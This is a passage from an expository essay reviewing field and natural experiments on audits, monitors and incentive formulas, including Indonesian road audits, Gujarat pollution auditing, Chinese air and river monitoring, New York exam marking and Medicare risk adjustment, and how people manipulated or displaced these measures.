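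This looks like displacement from theft to nepotism. An official who feared an audit might have hired his cousins because he trusted them to work hard, but in that case he should also have hired more people with many other social ties, and the data showed no clear sign of that. Relatives were also more likely than other people to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken called this evidence suggestive and "by no means definitive".

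His figures allow a rough estimate of how much the nepotism could have cost.

| | Relatives of village officials | Relatives of the project head |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households surveyed | 30% | 6% |
| Rise in the chance of paid work | 7.9 points | 13.8 points |
| Extra households with work, per 100 surveyed | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Together that is 3.2 extra households in every 100, compared with about 30 in every 100 that had work, so roughly 11 percent of the jobs moved to relatives. Unskilled labour made up about 20 percent of reported spending on the roads, which makes the jobs that moved worth about 2.1 percent of spending. The audits saved 8.5 points, so nepotism could have offset about a quarter of the gain.

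The true figure is probably lower, because this calculation treats the whole wage as a loss even though the relatives worked for it. Wages for work that nobody did would already count as missing, since the engineers estimated the wage bill from the work the road required. But the calculation leaves out skilled jobs. If all the rest of the road budget had gone on skilled wages, and these had moved to relatives at the same rate, the figure would rise to 38 percent. It would reach 67 percent if the saving were also only 4.8 points, Olken's lowest estimate. Even then, the audits would reduce losses overall, as long as nepotism was the only displacement. Olken did not study kickbacks at the district or national level.

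He also warned that this was a single round of audits, and that over several years village officials could get to know the auditors and learn how to bribe them. He suggested rotating auditors frequently. He estimated that one round had a net benefit to society of about $250 per village.

### When villagers do the monitoring

Olken ran a second randomised experiment in the same villages. The road teams had to account for their spending at three public meetings, but the village head usually decided whom to invite, and in Java it is rude to attend uninvited. In about a third of the villages, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another third, they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and had someone read out a summary of the replies.

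Attendance rose by about 40 percent in the villages that received only invitations, but missing spending on the roads hardly changed. The missing share was 25.2 percent in villages with neither measure, 23.0 percent in those with only invitations and 22.8 percent in those with both invitations and forms. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The average combines different results for labour and materials. Invitations cut missing spending on labour from 36.9 to 18.0 percent. Missing spending on materials, a much larger part of the budget, showed no real change, going from 20.9 to 22.1 percent. Olken's explanation is that villagers who came to the meetings defended their own wages but had little personal reason to argue about materials. He found some sign that theft moved from labour to materials, especially in villages that also faced an audit, but the pattern was too weak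 to rule out chance.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. Missing spending on the roads fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the calculation, when schoolchildren took the forms home. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them, even though the comments were more favourable. Presumably the heads had given the forms to their friends. A district that asked head teachers to choose the parents who review their schools would have the same problem.

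Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that participation reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points in villages without a guaranteed audit, and by almost nothing in villages with one. Missing spending averaged 30.3 percent with neither an audit nor extra participation, 19.2 percent with only an audit, 21.2 percent with only invitations or forms sent through schools, and 20.1 percent with both. Villagers in audited villages were also less likely to attend meetings and raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with those.

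This result comes from subgroups that the experiment was too small to study well. If it is right, adding a second check can weaken the first, and an institution that judges its protection by the number of safeguards it has will overestimate that protection.

### Who pays the auditor

The Indonesian auditors worked for the state. But in many markets, including financial accounting, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor. This gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

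*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were sensible on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

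Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

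To find out how honestly auditors reported under the usual system, the researchers also sent the colleges to check some of the plants still using it. These back-checks did not affect anyone's pay, and the regulator did not see them. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit.

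| Share of particulate readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but some remained, as the gap between 39 and 14 percent shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution when they were assigned at random and paid centrally than when the plant was their customer, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

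The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to who paid. The reform also raised the fee, added back-checks and later rewarded accuracy, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one. The parts probably also depend on each other. A plant that can choose its auditor will avoid a strict one, and without back-checks an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant.

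To see whether pollution fell as reports became more honest, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11.

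The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the plants did discharge less of it. Diluting the waste water would have lowered the measured concentration without reducing the amount of pollution, but it would also have increased the volume of waste water, which did not change. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, again a difference that could have been due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's records help explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10 percent of cases when it found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when the reading was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave plants little reason to clean up unless they were among the worst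 polluters.

Like Olken, the researchers worried about the longer term. Their experiment lasted two years, and they acknowledged that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Continuous monitors with a price on pollution

Several of the same researchers later worked with the Gujarat regulator on a system that charged plants for every unit of particulates they emitted. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat. The regulator ordered all of them to install monitors that continuously recorded the total mass of particulates leaving the chimney. The old measure recorded only the concentration of particulates in a half-hour sample taken during a visit.

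A lottery then placed 162 of the plants in a market. The regulator set a cap on their combined emissions and issued permits up to that cap, giving 80 percent to the plants for free and auctioning the rest. Plants could trade permits, and any plant that held too few at the end of a four-to-six-week period paid a fine. The other 156 plants also had monitors but stayed under the old limits and inspections.

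Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the other plants. They held enough permits 99 percent of the time, whereas before the experiment only 66 percent had met the old standards. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a plant in the market can meet its obligation by buying permits instead of cutting its emissions.

Both groups had monitors, so the 20 to 30 percent fall is the effect of adding the market. The experiment does not show what the monitors achieved by themselves. Under India's ordinary rules, regulators can use continuous readings to decide where to investigate but not as legal grounds for a penalty, so owners of plants outside a market have less reason to care about the readings.

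Other things also changed besides the price of permits. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the lower emissions partly to better compliance and partly to a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and that the regulator tightened further after seeing how cheap permits were. They separately estimate that trading reduced the cost of controlling pollution by 11 percent for the same total emissions.

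The two Gujarat experiments suggest why better information can have such different effects, although they do not isolate the effect of a price. In the audit experiment, a plant gained little by cleaning up if it was slightly over the limit, and nothing if it was already under it. In the market, every kilogram of emissions a plant avoided meant it could sell more permits or buy fewer.

A price on each kilogram of emissions also gives a plant a reason to interfere with the monitor. Readings regularly went missing in Surat, and the factories blamed their internet connections. Think Global Health, an online magazine, reports that the regulator then decided to fill every gap with a high default value. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Michael Greenstone told the magazine. Giving absent pupils a zero in the reading test would work the same way.

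Better monitors also let the regulator in Surat limit particulate emissions directly, which was closer to targeting the harm itself. An earlier particulate market in Chile, where such monitoring was not available, limited boiler capacity instead, so a factory got no credit for cleaning its smoke or switching to a better fuel. But the Surat permits still covered only particulates. A plant could in principle save money by neglecting another pollutant, and a fall in particulate emissions would not reveal that.

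It isn't clear how easily other places could copy this. The researchers worked with regulators for a decade, during which India first had to write technical standards for the monitors. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that pollution boards in other states may lack the capacity to run such a market.

### Cameras for teachers and exemptions for nurses

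A regulator can weaken a check by choosing which readings count, even if the measuring instrument stays the same. Two experiments on attendance in rural India show how much this matters.

The first experiment took place in 120 informal one-teacher schools. *Monitoring Works*, an early version of the study by Duflo and Hanna, describes how 60 of the teachers, chosen at random, received a camera with a tamper-proof date and time. A child photographed the teacher and the other pupils at the start and end of each school day, and the teacher's salary depended on the number of days attended. The published version, *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012), reported that teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools.

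Teachers could have turned up for the photographs and done nothing in between. Their pay did not depend on what the children learned, so test scores were an untargeted measure. The children's scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, which suggests that teachers spent at least some of the extra time teaching.

The change of title from *Monitoring Works* to *Incentives Work* reflects a question about whether the cameras or the new pay rule caused the difference. The experiment introduced both together, so the lottery cannot separate their effects. *Incentives Work* instead models how teachers decide each day whether to go to work, and concludes that the financial incentive alone could explain the difference. On that reading, the cameras mattered because they made it possible to base pay on actual attendance, and cameras without the pay rule might have done little.

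The second experiment, described in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008), monitored government nurses. A non-governmental organisation recorded whether the nurses were at their health centres, and the government promised to punish those who were absent most often. The scheme worked very well at first. But after a few months, the local health administration began to allow the nurses more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count against them. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect.

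The nurses still missed work, but more of their absences had official permission, so nobody needed to falsify the attendance records. With the administration's approval, the nurses had shifted from absences that carried a penalty to absences that did not. More accurate records could not have stopped this, because the organisation recording attendance had no power over the exemptions.

The teachers' scheme left less room for this, because a fixed rule set their pay from the dated photographs. But the teachers also worked in informal schools, while the nurses were government employees whose managers had to deal with their complaints. Because the workers and employers differed, the two experiments can't prove that discretion over exemptions made the difference. The nurses' scheme does show the risk of short experiments, since researchers who stopped after the first few months would have reported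 a success.

### Bonuses for test scores in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh

Two further experiments rewarded teachers for their pupils' test scores, and compared those scores with scores on tests or in subjects that carried no reward. They changed the incentives more than the quality of the measurement, but they help show when a target on test scores improves learning.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in Kenya. In a randomly chosen half, teachers could win prizes if their school did well in the district exams. To discourage schools from keeping weaker pupils out of the exams, the scheme penalised them for pupils who did not take them. The penalty worked, and more pupils took the exams.

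Scores rose on the exams that counted for the prizes but not on other exams that had no link to them. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The organisers had closed off one form of selection, and the teachers put their extra effort into coaching.

The results from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were much better. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reported on government primary schools where teachers earned bonuses for improvements in their pupils' mathematics and language scores. After two years, pupils in these schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although no bonus depended on those subjects.

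| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| What earned the reward | School results in district exams | Gains in mathematics and language scores |
| Rewarded results | Higher | Higher |
| Unrewarded results | No gain on unrelated exams | Gains in science and social studies |
| What the comparison can reveal | Coaching for a particular exam | Neglect of other subjects |

The tests themselves may be part of the explanation. In Andhra Pradesh, they included textbook-style questions as well as questions that required pupils to understand an idea and apply it in an unfamiliar form. The Indian measure was broader in this respect, even though it covered only two subjects. Pupils improved on both kinds of question. A teacher who expects unpredictable questions has less to gain from drilling and more from ordinary teaching.

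The form of the reward may have mattered too. In Kenya, all eligible teachers in a school shared in a prize that depended on how the school compared with others, so one teacher's extra work did little to improve her chances of winning. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers earned money for any improvement above a minimum, and in half of the bonus schools each teacher's payment depended on her own pupils' improvement. These terms gave teachers a more direct reason to teach better throughout the year.

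Teaching one subject may also have helped children in another, instead of drawing the teacher's effort away from it. A child who reads well can learn more from a science textbook, so time spent on language in these schools may have raised science scores.

The two experiments are harder to compare than their opposite results make it seem, because their unrewarded measures test for different things. The Kenyan measure could detect whether teachers had coached pupils for one exam. In Andhra Pradesh, the gains in science and social studies show that teachers did not sacrifice those subjects, but they are weaker evidence about coaching in mathematics and language. The questions that required understanding are more direct evidence about coaching, although they were part of the test that determined the bonus. A cleaner experiment would offer every school the same bonus, randomly assign schools to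 a predictable test or a broader one, and then give all pupils a third test that did not affect anyone's pay.

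## Natural experiments in which readings became harder to falsify

Governments sometimes keep a measure but stop letting the people whose performance it tracks take the readings. China did this with air pollution, New York with its high school exams and Indonesia with its national exams. Each change reached different places at different times, so researchers can compare results shortly before and after a switch, or places that switched early with places that switched late. Economists call this a *natural experiment*. It gives less certainty than a randomized experiment because places weren't assigned to the new system at random, but it can show what happens when a check covers a whole school system or country.

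### Automated air monitors in China

Chinese city officials win promotion partly by meeting targets set in Beijing, and in recent years cleaner air has become an important one. The cities' environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined reports from 2001 to 2010 on PM10, the airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. About half of the cities had suspicious readings around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day", much as auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. But a cluster reveals only falsification around the cut-off, so this method would miss a city that took a third off every reading.

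Automation made it possible to estimate the total. The central government connected the stations to a network that sends it readings in real time, publishes them every hour and raises an alert when neighbouring stations' readings conflict. Cities bought new instruments for other pollutants but kept measuring PM10 with the same equipment and method, so new instruments could not explain a change in the PM10 figures.

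*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used a method called *regression discontinuity*. The researchers lined up readings by the number of days before or after each city's switch, fitted one trend to the days before and another to the days after, and measured the gap between the two trends at the switch. A city's air may improve or worsen over a year, but there is no reason for it to change abruptly on the day officials lose control of the figures. A gap on that day therefore reflects a change in reporting, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The researchers had switching dates for 123 cities and readings from 654 stations.

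On average, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Many cities made the switch on 1 January, in the dirtiest season, so the researchers adjusted for the month and the weather. Officials might also have hidden the jump by picking a date when the air was about to improve. This was less likely in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline, and the jump there was larger, at 57 micrograms.

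The most convincing check used satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles block, which did not change at the switch. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under other ways of accounting for the weather. In one subset of the data, they found a change in the satellite measure, but it was too small to matter.

The jump in reported PM10 is an estimate of how much officials had been hiding. It does not show that automation cleaned the air. Reported levels rose in 2012 and 2013 while satellite data indicated a gradual improvement, so anyone who trusted the official figures would have thought the air was getting worse.

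The correction lasted as long as the researchers followed it. Compared with cities that had not yet switched, readings stayed roughly 24 to 32 percent higher throughout the following year, and they no longer clustered at the official cut-offs.

Some cities had falsified their figures more than others. Among 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, the jump was statistically significant in 33 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Under-reporting was worst in poorer cities and in those with the dirtiest air, where an accurate figure would have hurt officials most. Officials had mostly falsified PM10, which determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent at the switch, and reported sulphur dioxide showed no significant change.

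Residents had apparently believed the false figures, or at least had not known how bad the air was. Online searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled right after automation and stayed higher, with a larger increase in cities that had falsified their data. Searches for air filters also rose. People who needed protection had probably been buying too little. But automation coincided with a public information campaign, so Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of the corrected numbers from that of the publicity.

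### Cleaning what reaches the monitor

Officials who can no longer change a reading can still change what reaches the instrument. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of air monitors. The monitor then correctly measures the air at its inlet, but that air no longer represents the rest of the city. Greenstone and colleagues thought this was probably less common than ordinary misreporting. They also found that PM10 readings tracked satellite data more closely after automation, which would be surprising if spraying had largely replaced false reports.

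Rivers provide better evidence because water carries pollution only downstream, so a monitoring station detects what factories discharge upstream of it but not what they discharge just below it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) applied regression discontinuity to places instead of dates, comparing polluting firms just upstream of a station with those just downstream. The government had chosen most of the sites in the 1990s for hydrological reasons, before the readings affected anyone's career.

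Firms just upstream discharged at least 57 percent less of the organic pollution covered by the national target. They were also at least 24 percent less productive, mainly because they had spent money on treatment equipment and cleaner processes that added nothing to output. The productivity difference appeared only in polluting industries, and only after 2003, when the central government began to link water readings to promotion. By an unwritten rule, city leaders who reach 57 have no further chance of promotion. For the same stations and rivers, the difference was large under younger leaders and insignificant under older ones.

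He, Wang and Zhang's *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018) describes officials responding directly to pollution readings. In December 2017, a city government ordered a list of polluting firms to shut down temporarily until readings at its three monitoring stations met the national standard.

This is effort diversion across locations. The upstream firms did clean up, and nobody falsified the readings. But people living below the monitoring station got less protection than those above it, solely because of where the station was.

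He and colleagues then compared older stations, where technicians tested the water by hand, with automatic ones that reported straight to the central government. The productivity gap was significantly larger at the automatic stations. They explain that local officials had been able to influence the manual readings, and so had less need to confront the factories. Once the readings were automatic, officials enforced the rules more strictly, but mainly within the few kilometres upstream where enforcement would improve the reading.

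A gap between neighbouring firms cannot show whether the downstream firms became dirtier than they would otherwise have been, because they may have carried on as before while their neighbours cleaned up. Total industrial discharge of the targeted pollutant fell by 27.6 percent between 2000 and 2007, so pollution did not just move past the stations. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whole counties and found that a new automatic station downstream reduced wastewater emissions in the counties above it by 22 percent. Deaths from digestive diseases fell by 2.26 per 10,000 people. As far as the study describes, no official's target depended on those deaths, so they are a useful check that the water had become safer.

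Gaps in time can have the same effect as gaps in space. Many American air monitors used to run only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to study the same areas and found that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. Every reading could be correct and still make the week's air look cleaner than it was. Chinese cities once had even more freedom, since they needed PM10 data for only 60 days to report an annual figure. The new rules raised this to 324 days. This part of the reform increased breadth as well as verification, because it put more of the year under observation.

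### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

High school students in New York have to pass state exams called the Regents to graduate. During most of the 2000s, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, which included essays and other open questions. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and a score of 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied the exams before and after the state stopped schools from marking their own students' papers.

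They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and compared it with the scores near those marks. Too few papers fell just below a pass mark, and about as many extra papers landed on or just above it. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 6 percent of all papers in the core subjects to a pass, including 44 percent of those close enough to a pass mark to be worth raising. The scores of younger pupils in the city, whose tests the state marked centrally, showed no such gap.

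A rule meant to make marking more accurate gave teachers an opportunity to raise scores. In mathematics and science, different teachers had to re-mark the open questions on any paper that scored from 60 to 64. Even honest re-marking under this rule would correct more harsh mistakes than lenient ones, because a student who deserved 63 but got 66 by luck kept the pass without a second look. But teachers were doing more than correcting mistakes, because the extra mathematics and science papers landed almost exactly on the pass mark.

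After newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011, the state banned re-marking. It then barred teachers from marking their own students' exams, starting in 2013. About half of the city's high schools joined a pilot of central marking in June 2012, which lets researchers separate the effects of the two changes.

| June exams | Marking rules | Near-miss papers raised to 65 or more, pilot schools | The same, other schools |
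|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks, and re-marks near misses | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school marks, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The ban removed most of the falsification, but some remained a year later in schools that still marked their own papers. Central marking removed the rest. The pilot schools were not a random sample, though their students had similar earlier scores to those at other schools, and officials said they had not used a formula to choose them. Dee and colleagues could not tell whether central marking would have worked alone, because no school tried it without the ban.

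It is less clear why teachers did it. Bonuses do not appear to have been the reason. Schools in a New York experiment with staff bonuses raised 41 percent of near misses, compared with 44 percent in schools without the bonuses. If teachers had been motivated by bonuses, they should have altered more scripts when the bonus was larger. Schools with poor official ratings did it about as often as schools with good ones, and the practice was already common before the federal and city systems for rating schools existed. The researchers' best explanation is that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. If so, weakening the incentives on teachers would not have stopped it, because they were responding to what students stood to lose.

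The reform hurt some of those students. Dee and colleagues compared changes in outcomes among students who scored near the pass mark with changes among students who scored comfortably above it. Of every 100 students whose scores teachers would once have raised, they estimate that about 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated as they would have anyway. About 23 never passed but would have missed graduation for another reason. Roughly 17 did not graduate but would have under the old marking. The remaining 10 retook the exam and went on to take courses required for an advanced diploma, which they would not otherwise have taken, although this last estimate is imprecise.

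So the false scores had helped some students graduate and let others move on without learning material they needed later. The researchers estimate that manipulation had added about 1,000 graduates a year across the city. They also cite a study of Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but led to fewer poor students entering college. Preventing fraud can also do harm when the pass mark stays the same, so a government may want to reconsider it at the same time.

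### Computer-based exams in Indonesia

AIGHD's *Moving from a Cheating Culture to a Learning Culture* (2020) notes that teachers often took part in cheating on Indonesia's national exams and that newspapers had written about it for years. Officials also benefited from high grades, so few people inside the system had a reason to stop the cheating.

Between 2015 and 2019, the government moved the exams from paper to computers, a group of schools at a time. In *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) found that scores fell by 0.5 standard deviations after a school switched. If scores follow a normal curve, a drop of that size would move a median result to about the 31st percentile. Scores fell further at schools whose earlier answer patterns had suggested cheating.

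Scores fell by a similar amount in schools with and without access to a computer lab. If unfamiliarity with computers were the main cause, scores should have fallen more in schools without access. Berkhout and colleagues concluded that the main reason was the lost opportunity to cheat.

In districts where most schools had switched to computer tests, the schools still using paper also cheated less, and their scores fell. One possible reason is that this kind of cheating needed many people to cooperate, and became riskier or harder to organise once most schools had stopped taking part. Because cheating fell in the paper schools too, comparing the two groups of schools may understate how much cheating the reform prevented.

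The earlier working paper, *From Cheating to Learning?*, reported that scores recovered within two years of the switch. The abstract of the 2024 article does not mention the recovery, so it may be a less secure finding than the initial fall in scores. AIGHD described the change as one from a culture of cheating to one of learning, and the recovery fits that description, because teachers who could no longer supply answers had a reason to teach.

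It also fits less encouraging explanations. Pupils may have got used to the computers, teachers may have learned what the new exams tended to ask, or schools may have found another way to cheat. As in the hypothetical district, only an untargeted measure could show whether the children had learned more.

### Where displacement could have shown up

These reforms quickly reduced falsification, and in New York they ended the kind that researchers could detect. They were more effective than the audits of Indonesian roads, perhaps because people no longer controlled the readings, whereas village teams still ran the road projects that auditors inspected. However, none of the studies followed its reform for a decade.

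They also differed in how much displacement they could have detected.

| Reform | Longest period observed | Checks outside the reading itself | Displacement they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitors, China | 12 months after the switch | Satellite data | Neglect of pollutants or problems outside the targets |
| Automatic river stations, China | Productivity to 2007 | Firms downstream, county emissions, deaths | Neglect of problems other than water |
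| Regents marking, New York | Marking to June 2013 | Retakes, graduation, advanced courses | Inflated course grades, changes in teaching |
| Computer exams, Indonesia | Rollout from 2015 to 2019 | Schools that still used paper | Coaching, neglect of untested subjects |

In New York, for example, teachers who could no longer raise an exam score could still be generous with course grades, which students also need to graduate. Dee and colleagues thought teachers probably already inflated these grades to some degree. But an inflated course grade could not make up for a failed Regents exam, so this displacement would have done little to help a student who had just missed 65. The study's method detects only a surplus of scores near the pass mark, so it misses generosity spread evenly across all scores.

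The strongest signs of diverted effort come from the river study and Zou's study of American air monitors, which both looked at places or days that the official instruments did not cover. The diversion on China's rivers persisted. He and colleagues could not follow productivity after 2007, but the gap in capital between upstream and downstream firms, which had driven the productivity gap, was even wider in the 2008 to 2012 data.

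## Natural experiments in which the formula became richer

Automatic monitors and central marking protected existing measurements without covering more goals. Governments have also tried adding to the formula. Some additions cover more of the goal, as when a district starts to test science. Others adjust for the difficulty of each case, so that a school isn't penalized for teaching weak readers. The linear model suggests that broadening the formula can achieve things that more precise measurement alone cannot. But the effect depends heavily on what the broader formula still leaves out and who supplies the new information.

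### How Medicare pays private insurers

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In the traditional programme, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Members can instead join a private plan through what is now called Medicare Advantage. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible members had done so, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments.

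The government pays a private plan a fixed sum for each member (*capitation*). The plan keeps what it doesn't spend on care and bears the loss if care costs more. It therefore has a reason to avoid needless treatment, but it also profits more from members who rarely see a doctor than from those who are often in hospital. A plan must accept everyone in its area who applies, at the same price, but it can still attract healthy people with advertising and free gym membership, and deter sick people by offering few cancer specialists.

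Until 2004, the payment depended mostly on a member's county and on facts such as age, sex and disability. Brown, Duggan and colleagues report in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* that such facts explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's medical spending. Earlier studies had found that people who moved to private plans cost 20 to 37 percent less than similar people who stayed in the traditional programme.

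*Risk adjustment* means paying a health plan more for members who are likely to need more care. In 2004, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began to phase in a formula based on diagnoses. It sorts about 15,000 diagnosis codes into seventy disease categories, and each category adds a weight to a member's *risk score*. A person with a score of 2 is expected to cost twice as much as the average person, so the plan receives twice the county's standard rate. CMS calculated the weights from traditional Medicare, where it could compare one year's diagnoses with the next year's spending.

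The new formula explained 11 percent of the variation in spending, up from 1 percent under the old one. But insurers could probably predict at least 20 to 25 percent, so a plan could still gain by acting on information the formula left out.

### A cheap patient with an expensive diagnosis

Brown and colleagues illustrated the problem using three equally common types of member. Their figures have no unit, but it helps to think of them as thousands of dollars.

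| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overpayment under the flat payment | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Payment once the formula includes cancer | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Overpayment under the new formula | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Under the flat payment, a plan that can influence who joins will look for healthy people, and the government overpays by $3,000 for each of them. If the plan kept the same members after the reform, the overpayment would disappear. But the plan now makes more money by looking for people whose cancer is in remission, because they cost less than their score predicts, and the overpayment rises to $3,500 per person.

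The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. If remission cost $7,000 and treatment $12,000, the plan would still choose patients in remission, but the overpayment would be $2,500, less than before the reform. A formula that paid separately for remission and treatment would match every payment in the table to its cost, so the plan would gain nothing by choosing some patients over others. Adding one dimension to the formula can therefore increase overpayment even when adding a second would eliminate it.

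Actual costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. A plan receives about $3,500 a year for a person with a score of 0.5, so the overpayment cannot exceed that amount even if the person never sees a doctor. Among people with a score of 5, a plan that avoided only the costliest tenth would gain more than $9,000 on each of the rest. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS until 2003 and later worked in private equity, told a conference in 2011 why expensive patients were attractive: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

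The change does not necessarily raise insurers' profits, because finding the cheapest cancer patients costs more than avoiding cancer patients altogether. In the example, the assumed search costs, on the same scale, are $1,000 for a healthy member and $2,000 for one in remission. The plan's profit then falls from $2,000 to $1,500, while the overpayment grows.

### Who joined after 2004

To see whether insurers behaved this way, the researchers used a national survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006, which included about 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Private plans did not report what they spent on each member, so the researchers looked at what people had cost in traditional Medicare the year before they moved. They also calculated the scores people would have had before 2004 under the new formula.

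| People who moved, compared with people who stayed | Before the reform | Change after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | Up by 0.106 |
| Cost in the previous year | $2,847 lower | No clear change |
| Cost, allowing for the risk score | About the same | Down by $1,218 |

Selection fell on the factors inside the formula and rose on those outside it. The people who joined private plans cost as little to cover as before, but more of them had diagnoses that raised the payment. The rise in scores was only weakly significant in the main calculation and became clearer when the researchers left out the most extreme scores.

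One disease category, which combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, shows how this could happen. Earlier medical research had found that a year of treatment cost about $1,900 less for breast cancer than for prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join a private plan, but men did not. Across the ten largest categories, divided by sex, people were generally more likely to join a private plan if the formula overpaid for them. This pattern did not exist before 2004.

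Insurers could also have selected members by ethnicity, which the formula did not include. Hispanic members with a history of heart failure cost on average $3,500 less than the new payment for them. Insurers had the data to discover this and could have aimed advertising at this group, but Brown and colleagues could not prove that they did.

The total overpayment was harder to estimate, because CMS raised payments to all private plans at about the same time, partly to soften the effect of the new formula. To avoid this problem, the researchers used deaths as an untargeted measure. Medicare recorded deaths for everyone, no payment depended on them, and care in the last year of life is very expensive.

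Private plan members were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. The old score accounted for roughly three-quarters of that difference, but after the reform the new score accounted for less than 30 percent. The unexplained part grew by about 0.6 percentage points. A year in which someone dies costs about $52,000 more, and multiplying the two figures gives an increase in overpayment of $317 per member per year.

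Including the general increase in payments, the total rose by between $736 and $988. The lower figure is about 9 percent of average spending per person in traditional Medicare, but only the $317 reflects a change in who joined. The working-paper version (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2011) put the increase at roughly $1,500, even without the special payments that eased the transition. The published article is more cautious and reports no evidence of a net fall in overpayments. Its evidence that selection moved to other dimensions is stronger than its evidence that this shift raised what the government paid.

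Patients did not clearly benefit either. Private plan members reported little or no improvement in their care, and across Medicare as a whole, people in poor health became less satisfied relative to healthy people. Their relative satisfaction should have risen if insurers had started to compete for the sick.

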